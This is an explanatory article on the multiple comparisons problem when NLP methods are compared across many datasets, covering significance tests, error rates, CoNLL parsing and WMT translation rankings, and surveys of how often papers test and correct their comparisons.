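# Multiple comparisons across many datasets in natural language processing evaluation

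## Why separate tests on many datasets can mislead

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language, in programs such as translators and spam filters. Researchers usually argue for a new method by running it and an older one on the same test data and comparing the scores. Around 2000, one source of text was often enough. Researchers tested leading English parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, mostly on Wall Street Journal articles. By 2017, when Dror, Baumer and colleagues published *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, testing on as many languages, domains and genres as possible was becoming a de facto standard.

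A dataset here is one test set on which researchers score the methods, representing one language, language pair, domain or genre. Researchers test on many datasets because a method that works on newspaper English may fail on Turkish or on telephone conversations. Good results on many kinds of text are evidence that an improvement is not limited to one of them. But each additional dataset also gives the new method another chance to come out ahead by luck, which statisticians call the multiple comparisons problem.

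Suppose a research group builds a new part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The group compares it with an older tagger on seven languages and gets the following (invented) accuracies, in per cent.

| Language | Old tagger | New tagger | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 90.1 | **90.4** | +0.3 | 0.21 |
| English | 93.2 | **93.3** | +0.1 | 0.38 |
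| Finnish | 86.0 | **88.4** | +2.4 | 0.003 |
| Greek | **92.5** | 92.3 | −0.2 | 0.66 |
| Hindi | 88.7 | **89.5** | +0.8 | 0.04 |
| Turkish | 84.9 | **85.3** | +0.4 | 0.17 |
| Vietnamese | **87.6** | 87.0 | −0.6 | 0.90 |
| Average | 89.0 | **89.5** | +0.5 | |

Researchers commonly summarize a table like this in three ways. They may count the bold figures and report that the new tagger wins on five of the seven languages. They may use the naive count, which is the number of rows with a p-value at or below 0.05, and report two significant wins, Finnish and Hindi. Or they may quote the last row and report an average gain of about half a point.

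The count of bold figures is the easiest to fault because it ignores chance. If the two taggers were equally good and each had an even chance of winning on each language, the new one would still win on five or more of the seven languages 23% of the time (29 of the 128 possible outcomes). The average does not show whether the improvement is small on every language or large on one. Here, Finnish contributes three quarters of the total gain, and without it the average difference falls from 0.46 to 0.13 points. The average also does not show how likely it is to be wrong.

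Dror and colleagues argue that counting significant wins is not a valid way to summarize results across datasets, even though each dataset's result has its own statistical test. They also argue that the NLP community was largely unaware of this problem.

### What a single test guarantees

Let M be the measure of performance, here accuracy, and let δ be the new method's score minus the old method's score on a dataset. The test sets two hypotheses against each other:

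- Null hypothesis: δ ≤ 0, the new method is no better than the old one on this dataset.
- Alternative hypothesis: δ > 0, the new method is better.

The scores show which tagger did better on the Hindi sentences in the test set. The hypotheses concern the wider body of Hindi text that those sentences represent, and whether the same tagger would still do better on another sample of it.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis, H0, were true. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, write it as Pr(δ(X) ≥ δ_observed | H0), where X is the dataset. For Hindi, a p-value of 0.04 means that a lead of 0.8 points or more would turn up about 4% of the time if the new tagger were no better than the old one. People often misread it as a 4% probability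 that the new tagger is no better. Before the experiment, the researcher sets a significance level, α, usually at 0.05. If the p-value is at or below α, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and declares a win.

Computing a p-value requires some idea of how much the lead would vary from one test set to another, and the researcher has only one test set. The paired bootstrap test therefore constructs virtual ones. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, follow the version in Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein's *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP* (2012) and illustrate it with ten documents, on which classifier A is right seven times and classifier B five times, a lead of 0.20. The computer draws ten documents at random from these ten, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The test is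 paired because each document brings both classifiers' results with it. The computer works out A's lead on this virtual test set and repeats the procedure perhaps 100,000 times. The virtual leads cluster around the observed lead of 0.20, whereas under the null hypothesis they should cluster around zero or below. To allow for this, the test counts only virtual leads at least 0.20 above their centre, which means leads of at least 0.40, twice the observed one. The p-value is the share of virtual test sets with such a lead. For the ten documents it is about 0.27, so seven right answers against five are very weak evidence that A is better. In another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, 47 of 10,000 virtual test sets have a lead at least twice the observed one, which gives a p-value of 0.0047 and would pass even a threshold of 0.01.

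In *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, Koehn (2004) had earlier described a simpler variant for translation systems, which draws 1,000 virtual test sets and declares one system better if it scores higher on at least 95% of them. Tests of this kind are still widely used, and *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) describes paired resampling on the same test items as the common basis of significance testing in NLP. The bootstrap assumes that the test set resembles the population it came from, so Dror and colleagues warn in their 2018 guide that it is less effective on small test sets.

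The test above is one-sided, since only a lead for the new method counts against the null hypothesis. In a two-sided test, the null hypothesis is that the two methods are equally good, and a large lead for either one counts against it. *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (2025) reports that two-sided paired tests are typical in information retrieval, the neighbouring field that studies search engines. If the test statistic has a symmetric distribution and the new method leads, the two-sided p-value is double the one-sided value. Hindi's p-value would then rise from 0.04 to 0.08, and the new tagger would keep only one of its two significant wins. Researchers therefore need to choose between the two kinds of test before they see the scores.

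A type I error, or false win, occurs when a researcher rejects a true null hypothesis and declares the new method better on a dataset where it is not. A type II error occurs when the researcher fails to reject a false null hypothesis and so misses a real improvement. The significance level caps the probability of a type I error at 5%, but it does not cap the probability of a type II error, which depends on the size of the true difference, the size of the test set and the choice of test. Statisticians usually report the complement of this probability, called power, which is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size.

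Koehn compared two translation systems using BLEU, which scores the overlap between the word sequences of a translation and those of a reference translation. One system beat the other by 2.0 points on 30,000 sentences. Koehn then compared them on 100 samples of 300 sentences each. The better system scored higher in 99 samples, but its lead was significant at the 95% level in only 65. The power to detect this difference was thus about 65%, so a researcher with a single sample of 300 sentences would have missed a real two-point advantage about one time in three. The lack of a significant win on five languages in the tagger table therefore does not show that the new tagger failed on them. Some of their test sets may be too small to reveal an improvement.

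### How false wins accumulate

Assume now that every single test is sound, and that the new tagger is exactly as good as the old one on every dataset. On any one dataset the probability of avoiding a false win is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If the datasets are independent, so that luck on one carries no information about luck on another, the probability of avoiding a false win on all N of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself N times. The probability of at least one false win is what remains:

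P(at least one false win) = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^N

The expected number of false wins is 0.05 × N.

| Datasets (N) | Probability of at least one false win | Expected number of false wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.302 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.642 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.994 | 5 |

The row for 100 datasets is an example from Dror and colleagues' 2017 article. The probability exceeds one half at 14 datasets, not a large number for a multilingual paper. Dependence between datasets, such as from shared texts, would change the middle column but not the right-hand one.

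The table describes two methods that are exactly equal. On datasets where the new method is actually worse, the probability of a false win is below 5%. The probabilities also fall if the researcher uses two-sided tests at the 0.05 level and counts only wins for the new method, because half of the 5% then consists of false wins for the old one. At 2.5% per dataset, the probability of at least one false win for the new method is still 16% on 7 datasets, 40% on 20 and 92% on 100.

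For the seven languages in the invented table, the formula gives a tagger with no advantage anywhere a 30% chance of at least one significant win, but only a 4.4% chance of two or more. The two significant results are therefore some evidence that the new tagger is better on at least one language, but much weaker evidence that it is better on both Finnish and Hindi. If the Finnish improvement is real and the taggers are equal on the other six languages, those six still have a 26% chance of producing at least one false win, and Hindi, with its p-value of 0.04, could easily be one.

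Separate tests on many datasets can each be sound and still add up to a misleading summary. Each test has a 5% error rate, and someone who needs a Hindi tagger, and who decided before seeing the results to look only at the Hindi row, can take the Hindi p-value at face value. But the 5% limit applies to a test chosen in advance, so it doesn't hold when a reader picks out rows because their p-values are small, or counts those rows and treats the total as the number of languages on which the method is better.

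Dror and colleagues also demonstrated the problem by simulating 100 independent domains on which two algorithms perform equally well. In that situation a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the researchers drew 100 random numbers from that range and treated them as p-values. They did this 1,000 times. The true number of domains with an improvement was always zero, but the preprint of their article reports that the naive count was above zero in 96.3% of the runs.

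That figure does not match the formula in the same preprint. The naive count exceeds zero whenever at least one of the 100 p-values is at or below 0.05, which has probability 0.994. Over 1,000 runs, chance would typically shift the share of such runs by two or three thousandths, but the gap is about three hundredths. The reported figure does match the probability of *two or more* false wins. The probability of no false win is 0.95^100 = 0.0059 and that of exactly one is 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 = 0.0312, which leaves 1 − 0.0059 − 0.0312 = 0.963. The calculation therefore probably left out the runs with exactly one false win.

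Another result from the simulation supports this reading. The researchers also tried a corrected count, which requires a p-value of 0.0005 or less to register any win. By the same arithmetic, this count should exceed zero in about 4.9% of runs. The preprint reports 0.1%, which is close to the 0.12% probability that the count reaches two or more. If this reading is right, the argument still holds, because the naive count errs in 99% of runs instead of 96%, and the corrected count still errs in fewer than 5%.

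Over many runs of this kind, the naive count averages five, and it reaches five or more in 56% of them. A research group whose method improves on no domain could therefore, more often than not, report significant improvements on at least five.

### Two ways to measure the error

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false win in a set of tests. The formula above gives this rate when the datasets are independent and the two methods perform equally well on all of them. If the new method is truly better on some datasets, only the remaining ones can produce false wins, so the rate is lower. Procedures that limit this rate require smaller p-values as the number of tests grows.

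A limit on the probability of even one false win, the family-wise error rate, may be stricter than a researcher needs. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false wins among all declared wins. Dror and colleagues consider it more suitable where one can tolerate some errors as long as they make up a small proportion of the claims. The two rates can differ greatly. If a new method is truly better on 40 of 100 independent datasets and exactly equal on the other 60, tests at the 5% level with 80% power will declare 32 true wins and 3 false ones on average. The family-wise error rate is then 1 − 0.95^60, or 95%, but the false discovery rate is only about 9%, since roughly 3 in every 35 declared wins are false. When there is no real improvement on any dataset, every declared win is false, so both rates equal the probability of declaring any win.

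In this example the naive count averages 35, while the true number of improvements is 40. The count is too low because the tests miss eight real improvements and add only three false wins. This can happen when real differences are common but the tests are weak. The naive count can also be too high, especially when real differences are rare.

### Datasets, systems, metrics and training runs

The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of systems, because k systems form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Comparing every pair of four systems on a single dataset requires six tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulates this case with four equally good language models and 2,000 repetitions. Without correction, the family-wise error rate was 0.192. The formula for six independent tests would predict 0.265, but the six comparisons reuse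 the scores of the same four models, so their errors tend to occur together. Variants of a single product can multiply the comparisons in the same way, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) raises the problem for evaluations of many models, prompts or agents.

Researchers also tend to use more than one measure of performance. Dror and colleagues surveyed papers from 2017 and found an average of 2.34 measures per paper at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference in the field, and 2.1 in the association's journal. Repeated training runs can also add comparisons. A neural network usually starts from random values, so training the same method twice produces systems with somewhat different scores. A researcher who trains several times and reports the best run has given the method several chances at a high score.

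These sources multiply one another. Four systems form six pairs, so seven languages and two measures give 6 × 7 × 2 = 84 possible tests, even with one training run per system. This section covers only the multiplicity that comes from many datasets, in the simplest case of two methods, one measure and N datasets. This case deserves separate treatment because readers naturally add up results from different datasets as evidence that a method works widely. Results on Hindi and Finnish are claims about different languages, while two measures on the same Hindi sentences are usually two views of a single claim about Hindi.

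### How many datasets, and which ones?

Dror and colleagues distinguish two questions. The *counting* question is how many datasets the new method is better on than the old one, and the *identification* question is which datasets those are. Researchers who rely on the naive count answer both questions by counting and listing the datasets with p-values at or below 0.05.

The two questions need separate answers because the evidence may settle only one of them. If a new tagger obtained a p-value of exactly 0.08 on each of seven independent languages, none of the results would be significant at the 0.05 level, so the naive count of improvements would be zero. But if the taggers were equally good on every language, the probability that all seven p-values would be 0.08 or lower is 0.08^7, or about two in a hundred million. The new tagger is therefore almost certainly better on at least one language,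 though the results don't show which. A reliable lower limit on the number of improvements might be enough for a company deciding whether to adopt the tagger across many languages, but a group that works only on Finnish needs to know whether the tagger is better on Finnish.

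## How CoNLL parsing and WMT translation tasks compare systems across languages

A shared task is a public competition in which many teams run their systems on the same test sets. Two series of shared tasks have done much to make testing on many languages normal. The Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) has held several on parsing. WMT, which began in 2006 as a workshop on machine translation and later became a conference, holds one on translation every year. CoNLL averages each parser's scores over all languages to produce a single ranking. WMT ranks translation systems separately for each language pair, which requires far more statistical tests.

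### Parsing: from one newspaper to 57 languages

Researchers train a parser on a treebank, a collection of sentences whose grammatical structure people have marked or corrected by hand. A useful treebank contains thousands to tens of thousands of sentences, which is why research at first concentrated on English, according to *CoNLL-X shared task on Multilingual Dependency Parsing* (Buchholz and Marsi, 2006). The standard English treebank consisted of Wall Street Journal articles, and researchers usually tested parsers on one section of it, which had about 2,400 sentences.

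Treebanks for other languages followed, but in different formats and with different annotation schemes. Researchers had not agreed on how to divide them into training and test data, or on which score to report, so parsers for languages other than English were rarely compared on exactly the same data. For the 2006 task, Buchholz, Marsi and two other organizers put treebanks for 13 languages into one format. Twelve were compulsory: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Danish, Dutch, German, Japanese, Portuguese, Slovene, Spanish, Swedish and Turkish. Bulgarian was optional, and the organizers left out English because they already had four Germanic languages. Each team had two to three months to build a parser that could learn all these languages, then four days to parse the test sentences.

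| Year | Competition | Test data | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | CoNLL | 13 languages | 19 teams |
| 2007 | CoNLL | 10 languages, plus a domain adaptation track | 23 systems in the multilingual track |
| 2012 | Parsing the web | 3 genres of English web text | 11 teams with 20 systems |
| 2017 | CoNLL | 81 test sets in 49 languages | more than 30 teams |
| 2018 | CoNLL | 82 test sets in 57 languages | about 25 teams |

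In the domain adaptation track that Nivre, Hall and colleagues (2007) describe, parsers learned from one kind of text and then had to parse another kind in the same language. In the 2012 competition, English parsers trained on newspaper text likewise had to parse answers from question-and-answer sites, newsgroup posts and online reviews. The best systems reached 80–84% accuracy, well below what parsers achieved on newspaper articles.

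The 2017 and 2018 tasks could cover so many languages because of Universal Dependencies, a project in which researchers around the world annotate treebanks using the same guidelines. There were more test sets than languages because some languages have several treebanks.

### One average for all languages

The parsers in the CoNLL tasks link each word to its head, the word it depends on, and label the link. In "the dog barks", the head of "dog" is "barks" and the label is "subject". The labelled attachment score is the percentage of words for which a parser finds both the right head and the right label. The 2006 organizers did not count punctuation in the score.

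They then computed each parser's ranking score in three steps:

1. They took a test set of about 5,000 scored words from each language.
2. They joined the 12 compulsory test sets into one, with 60,025 scored words.
3. They computed the labelled attachment score on this joint test set and ranked the parsers by it.

Because the 12 test sets were almost equal in size, the result matches the macro-average, which gives every dataset the same weight whatever its size, to the first decimal. The 2017 and 2018 tasks had test sets of very different sizes, so the organizers computed the macro-average directly. A small test set in a language with little training data counted as much as a large one in Czech.

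The two best parsers of 2006 came from teams led by Ryan McDonald and Joakim Nivre. Their labelled attachment scores, in per cent, were as follows.

| Language | McDonald's team | Nivre's team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | **66.9** | 66.7 | +0.2 |
| Chinese | 85.9 | **86.9** | −1.0 |
| Czech | **80.2** | 78.4 | +1.8 |
| Danish | 84.8 | 84.8 | 0.0 |
| Dutch | **79.2** | 78.6 | +0.6 |
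| German | **87.3** | 85.8 | +1.5 |
| Japanese | 90.7 | **91.7** | −1.0 |
| Portuguese | 86.8 | **87.6** | −0.8 |
| Slovene | **73.4** | 70.3 | +3.1 |
| Spanish | **82.3** | 81.3 | +1.0 |
| Swedish | 82.6 | **84.6** | −2.0 |
| Turkish | 63.2 | **65.7** | −2.5 |
| Total score | **80.3** | 80.2 | +0.1 |

Before rounding, the lead in the total score is about 0.075 points, or about 45 of 60,025 words. McDonald's parser is ahead on six languages and Nivre's on five. The near-tie in the total hides differences of two or three points in both directions, and the overall ranking would have been a poor guide for someone who needed a Turkish parser. Other parsers' rankings varied much more, with two placing seven positions higher for Turkish than overall and one placing eight positions higher for Dutch.

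Buchholz and Marsi concluded that results on one or two languages do not prove that one algorithm is better for parsing in general than another that scores slightly lower. Their argument supports testing on many languages, but the table also shows that a small lead in the average means little. The total can also reflect things other than parsing quality. One team submitted results for only six of the compulsory languages and averaged 68% on those, but its total was 34.2% because the other six counted as zero.

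The organizers also tested for significance. In each column of their results, they bolded the highest score and every score that was not significantly worse at the 0.05 level. They used stratified shuffling, which compares two parsers on the same sentences. It swaps the parsers' results on randomly chosen sentences, recomputes the gap between their scores, and repeats this many times. If the parsers are equally good, the swaps should make no difference on average. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

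Comparing the best parser with every other one on each of the 13 languages takes 222 tests, after allowing for missing submissions. Buchholz and Marsi do not mention any correction for the number of parsers or languages. The bold type therefore applies to each language separately, and a false win here means that an equally good parser is left out of the best group.

The one statistical advantage of comparing averages is that it requires fewer tests. Thirty parsers form 435 pairs, so comparing only their averages takes 435 tests. Comparing every pair on each of the 81 test sets of 2017 would take 35,235.

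### Translation: from six language pairs to thirty

The first WMT task, in 2006, covered translation from English into French, German and Spanish, and from each of those languages into English. Each direction counts as a separate language pair, so there were six. The texts were mostly speeches from the European Parliament, with some news commentary. The task later focused on news, then broadened again into what the organizers now call general translation. It had 11 language pairs in 2024 and 30 in 2025.

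*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 60 systems. Teams submitted 36, and the organizers added the other 24, which were 20 large language models, three public online services and one older translation model.

The paper gives a total of 30 language pairs, but its two lists add up to 31, with 16 pairs evaluated by humans and 15 evaluated only automatically. The total is probably 30 because it counts English to Serbian once, although the pair appears in the first list in Cyrillic and in the second in Latin script.

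The call for participation supports this reading. In it, WMT (2025) announced 15 main pairs and "additional 15 languages", but the list of additional languages has 16 entries, one of which is the second Serbian script. Italian was then still listed for automatic evaluation. It later moved to human evaluation, which explains why the paper lists 16 human-evaluated pairs although its abstract gives the number as half of the 30.

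The test set for each language pair also mixes domains. The organizers collected texts from six: news, literature, speech, social media, education and dialogue. No source language had all six, and the human evaluation covered four or five per pair. The organizers aimed for about 9,000 words in each domain, but the number of independent texts varied widely. The English speech data came from 62 short video clips. The English literary data came from two chapters of one amateur story, so a good score on it is mainly evidence of how well a system translates that story.

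The organizers also made the news, speech and social media tests harder by using a model to estimate how difficult each document would be to translate and keeping the most difficult ones. The scores therefore probably understate how well the systems translate ordinary texts.

### From human scores to ranks and clusters

WMT25 had too many systems for people to judge them all in every language pair, so the organizers used automatic metrics to choose about 18 per pair. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) gave the automatic ranking in advance, with a notice that the human ranking would replace it. The organizers reserved eight places for systems in the constrained track, which admits only openly available models with at most 20 billion parameters. Some metrics favour systems tuned to them, so the selection was not neutral.

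For 14 of the 16 language pairs, the annotators marked the errors in each segment, usually about a paragraph, and then scored the segment from 0 to 100. The organizers collected 326 to 450 judgements per system in each of these pairs, with two judgements for most segments. For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, they used a protocol that computes a penalty from the number, type and severity of the errors, so those scores are negative.

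Kocmi and colleagues then built each ranking as follows:

1. They averaged the scores of all a system's segments, without balancing the domains, and sorted the systems by this average.
2. They compared systems in pairs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and called a difference significant if the p-value was below 0.05.
3. They gave each system a range of ranks. Starting from the system's own place, the range extends upwards and downwards until it meets a system that is significantly different.
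4. They grouped the systems into the largest possible number of clusters such that no range in one cluster overlaps with a range in another.

The Wilcoxon test uses the differences between two systems' scores on the same segments. Suppose system A's score minus system B's is +5, −1, +8 and +3 on four segments. The test first ranks these differences by size, ignoring their signs, so 1, 3, 5 and 8 get ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4. It then adds up the ranks of the segments on which each system scored higher, which gives 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 for A and 1 for B. If neither system had an advantage, the two sums would tend to be similar, so a very uneven split over many segments produces a small p-value. Four segments are too few for any split to reach the 0.05 level in a two-sided test.

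For Czech to Ukrainian, the organizers ranked a professional human translation along with the systems.

| Place | System | Average score | Range of ranks | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 1–2 | first |
| 2 | GPT-4.1 | 92.1 | 1–3 | first |
| 3 | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 91.8 | 2–3 | first |
| 4 | GemTrans | 90.2 | 4–8 | second |
| 5 | Human translation | 90.1 | 4–6 | second |
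| 6 | Mistral-Medium | 89.4 | 4–10 | second |
| 7 | Claude 4 | 89.1 | 6–10 | second |
| 8 | DeepSeek-V3 | 89.0 | 4–10 | second |
| 9 | CommandA-WMT | 88.7 | 6–10 | second |
| 10 | Gemma-3-27B | 88.6 | 6–10 | second |

Two systems in the same cluster can differ significantly. Gemini's rank range ends at 2, so it was significantly better than Shy-hunyuan-MT in third place. They share a cluster only because GPT-4.1, ranked between them, was not significantly different from either.

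The order of the average scores can also be inconsistent with the test results. The human translation was significantly different from Claude 4, which averaged 89.1, but not from DeepSeek-V3, which averaged 89.0. This can happen because the systems are sorted by average score, while the Wilcoxon test uses the ranks of the score differences.

A single test result can therefore change a published rank. The human translation's range ends at 6 because the translation did significantly better than Claude 4, which placed seventh. If that result were a false win, the correct range would be 4–8, since the next significant difference is with the ninth-place system.

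### How many false wins to expect

Twenty systems form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so comparing every pair of systems on 15 language pairs takes 190 × 15 = 2,850 tests. If all the systems were equally good in every language pair, two-sided tests at the 0.05 level would still produce an expected 0.05 × 2,850 = 142.5 false wins, or 9.5 for each language pair.

These numbers are close to the real ones from WMT25, where 13 of the 16 rankings have 19 entries, counting the human translation, and the other three have 18, 20 and 21. Together the rankings contain 2,776 pairs, for which about 139 false wins would be expected.

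In their account of the ranking, Kocmi and colleagues name the test and its level but don't mention a correction for the number of system pairs or language pairs, or say whether the test was one-sided or two-sided. If they used a one-sided test in favour of whichever system had the higher average, they would have chosen its direction after seeing the scores. Its real error rate would then be close to 10%, and the 2,850 tests would produce about 285 false wins.

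If the 190 tests were independent, the probability of at least one false win would be 99.99%, but they reuse the scores of only 20 systems. If the 20 average scores are independent and normally distributed around the same value, the probability is about 92% for a single language pair.

Testing fewer pairs does not necessarily lower the probability of at least one false win. Under the same assumptions, some pair among the 20 systems differs significantly if and only if the systems with the highest and lowest averages do. A researcher who compares only the top scorer with the others, as the CoNLL organizers did in 2006, runs 19 tests instead of 190 but still compares the highest with the lowest. This reduces the expected number of false wins without changing the probability of at least one.

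Assuming that all systems are equal gives the worst case, and the WMT25 systems were far from equal. For English to Egyptian Arabic, average scores run from 77.0 for GPT-4.1 to 0.9 for the last-placed system, a gap too large to plausibly be luck. False wins can arise only between systems that are about equally good, so the WMT25 rankings probably contain well under 139 of them. But readers care most about the order of neighbouring systems, particularly at the top.

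The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the probability of any false win among 2,850 tests at or below 5%, the organizers would need to require a p-value below about 0.0000175. With a few hundred judgements per system, many real differences would then go undetected and the clusters would become much larger. A reader who cares about only one language pair, chosen in advance, needs to correct for only 190 tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.00026.

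WMT does not combine the 16 rankings into one score. Kocmi and colleagues instead name Gemini 2.5 Pro the best system overall because it was in the top cluster for 14 of the 16 language pairs, leaving out human translations. In Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Japanese to Chinese, the human translation is alone in the top cluster and Gemini is in the second. With human translations included, Gemini is in the top cluster for 10 pairs. Counting only the pairs in which Gemini shares its cluster with no other system gives 9.

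The choice of Gemini as the best system does not depend on these details or on the missing correction. Gemini has the highest average of any machine system in 13 of the 16 rankings, counting Italian, where it ties at the printed precision. If 18 systems were equally good, each would come first in about one ranking in 18. Chance could much more plausibly explain narrow results such as Gemini's significant lead of 1.1 points over Shy-hunyuan-MT in Czech to Ukrainian.

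### More judgements for the leading systems in 2026

The call for participation for 2026 (WMT, 2026) listed 23 language pairs, 11 of them new, including English to Northern Sámi and to Ligurian, a regional language of Italy. The organizers also planned to change how they collect the human scores. People would judge all the submitted systems except broken ones, so automatic metrics would no longer choose the finalists. The evaluation would be contrastive, a term that *Contrastive ESA* (2026) also uses for human evaluation of multiple translations at once. It would also use dynamic sampling, in which the number of judgements a system receives depends on how well it has done so far. The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the results paper with the subtitle *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*.

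The call does not specify the sampling rule. Several of the organizers also co-wrote *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026), which studies such rules. In one of its methods, annotators first judge every system on the same initial segments. The method then ranks the systems by their average score so far and randomly draws the next system to judge, with a probability inversely proportional to its rank. It updates the ranking after each new judgement and continues until the budget runs out.

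With 20 systems, the current leader would have a 27.8% chance of receiving the next judgement, the second system 13.9% and the last 1.4%, compared with 5% each if all were treated equally. Zouhar and colleagues prove that this rule is best for a measure of ranking accuracy that gives most weight to the top places, if the estimated averages are independent and normally distributed and all systems' scores vary equally. They note that real scores do not meet the last condition. In simulations with translation data, dynamic sampling improved the rankings among the top systems.

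More judgements for the leading systems increase the power to tell them apart. The top was already the clearest part of most WMT25 rankings. In 12 of the 16, first place differed significantly from second, and the widest ranges of ranks were further down. Extra judgements do not reduce the number of comparisons, and 20 systems still form 190 pairs in every language. Dynamic sampling also complicates the tests. An ordinary Wilcoxon test assumes that the number of segments does not depend on the scores, but under dynamic sampling it does. A system with an unlucky start falls in the ranking and receives fewer further judgements that could correct the error, while a system with a lucky start receives more, and its average soon moves back towards its true value. The averages of the lower-ranked systems therefore tend to be somewhat too low, and a test that ignores the sampling rule can have an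 error rate other than 5%.

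## How often research papers test and correct their comparisons

Researchers choose the datasets and statistics for their own papers, whereas the organizers of a shared task choose one way of comparing all the systems. Three rates describe what researchers do: the share of papers that make many comparisons, the share that test any of them for significance, and the share that correct for the number of tests. These rates are easy to confuse because the correction rate can be a share of all papers with many comparisons or only of those that also ran tests.

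### How many languages and datasets papers use

Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022), in *Square One Bias in NLP*, classified the 461 talks at the 2021 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and found that 69.4% of the papers evaluated only on English. The share was 90.5% among papers on dialogue systems and zero among the 58 papers in the machine translation and multilinguality track.

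A paper on English can still use many datasets. In their 2018 guide, Dror and colleagues reviewed the 180 long papers from the 2017 ACL meeting that compared at least two methods, and 110 (61%) used more than one dataset. If this share and the English-only share applied to the same year, at least 30% of papers would have tested on several English datasets. Comparisons across domains and genres therefore probably cause the multiple-comparisons problem as often as comparisons across languages do.

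Better counts exist for papers that set out to cover many languages. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (2024) examined 110 papers that claim to use a typologically diverse set of languages, meaning languages that differ in their grammatical structure. Four don't name the languages. The others use from 2 to 90 languages, with a median of 11, and half use between 8 and 18. If two methods are equally good and the datasets are independent, the chance of at least one false win is 43% on 11 datasets and 60% on 18. The median number of languages across all NLP papers is certainly lower, since most don't claim this kind of breadth.

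Developers of large language models vary even more. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) lists the benchmarks that developers used when they released openly available multilingual models. The most popular was Flores-200, a translation test in 200 languages, used in eleven releases. Salamandra's developers tested on 3 of the 35 languages their model supports, and EMMA-500's developers on 199 of 546. Among the ten releases with a known number of tested languages, the two middle values are 15 and 22. Kreutzer and colleagues could not establish the number for Qwen2.

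Researchers typically evaluate models trained on more than 100 languages on only a handful of languages, which *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues, 2024) attributes to a lack of test data. New benchmarks are providing more of this data. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) covers 30 languages and five types of problem, so one model can beat another on up to 150 combinations.

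### How many papers run a test

Researchers were counting significant wins before the multilingual benchmarks appeared. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, read five years of papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and kept the 174 that compared at least two classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. These papers usually presented their results in a table of classifiers and datasets. The percentages below are shares of the relevant papers in each year.

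| | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant papers | 19 | 45 | 25 | 31 | 54 |
| Any overall comparison | 53% | 44% | 44% | 26% | 45% |
| Count of wins | 5% | 4% | 0% | 6% | 9% |
| Count of significant wins | 16% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 6% |

The last row corresponds to about 15 of the 174 papers, or 9%, though only about two papers in five made any formal overall comparison. Demšar did not record informal remarks such as "our method wins on most datasets", so the share of authors who argued from a count was probably higher than 9%.

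Dror and colleagues found a significance test in 63 of the 180 papers from the 2017 ACL conference, or 35%. In the journal *Transactions of the ACL* (TACL), 18 of 33 papers had one. Of the 63 conference papers, 21 did not name their test, and another 6 used one that Dror and colleagues consider wrong for the data, such as a t-test on a classification task. That leaves 36 of the 180 papers, or one in five, with a named and suitable test.

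*Not All Claims are Created Equal* (Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) examined all 439 papers of ACL 2018 and found that 73 used p-values (17%), 6 used confidence intervals and none used Bayesian methods. This share is much lower than the 2017 figure, probably because the papers were counted differently and not because researchers had abandoned testing within a year. The 2017 count covered only long papers with experiments, while the 2018 count covered everything the conference published. The 2018 count may also have used a stricter definition of what qualifies as using a p-value. Only 42 of the 196 long papers from 2017 named their test (21%), which is much closer to the 2018 figure.

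Sadeqi Azer and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to about 450 NLP researchers and received 55 replies. About 82% expected a claim that one method "significantly improves" on another to rest on a hypothesis test. Almost all the ACL 2018 papers use "significant" or a variant of it, so readers probably assume tests were run when often they were not. Although 86% of respondents were at least fairly confident they could interpret a p-value, only a small percentage correctly answered a basic question about one. The response rate was only 12%, so these percentages are rough, and people interested in statistics may have been more likely to reply.

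Machine translation research shows evidence of a real decline in significance testing. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) read 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared at least two translation systems, and recorded whether each paper ran any significance test on the difference between automatic scores. A paper that mentioned no test got a "no", but a single test was enough for a "yes", even if the paper covered ten language pairs. Even under this lenient rule, the share of papers with a test peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016.

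One possible cause is that authors increasingly copied scores from earlier papers. This was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of the papers in 2019 and 2020 included copied scores. A paired test needs both systems' output on every sentence, which a copied score does not provide.

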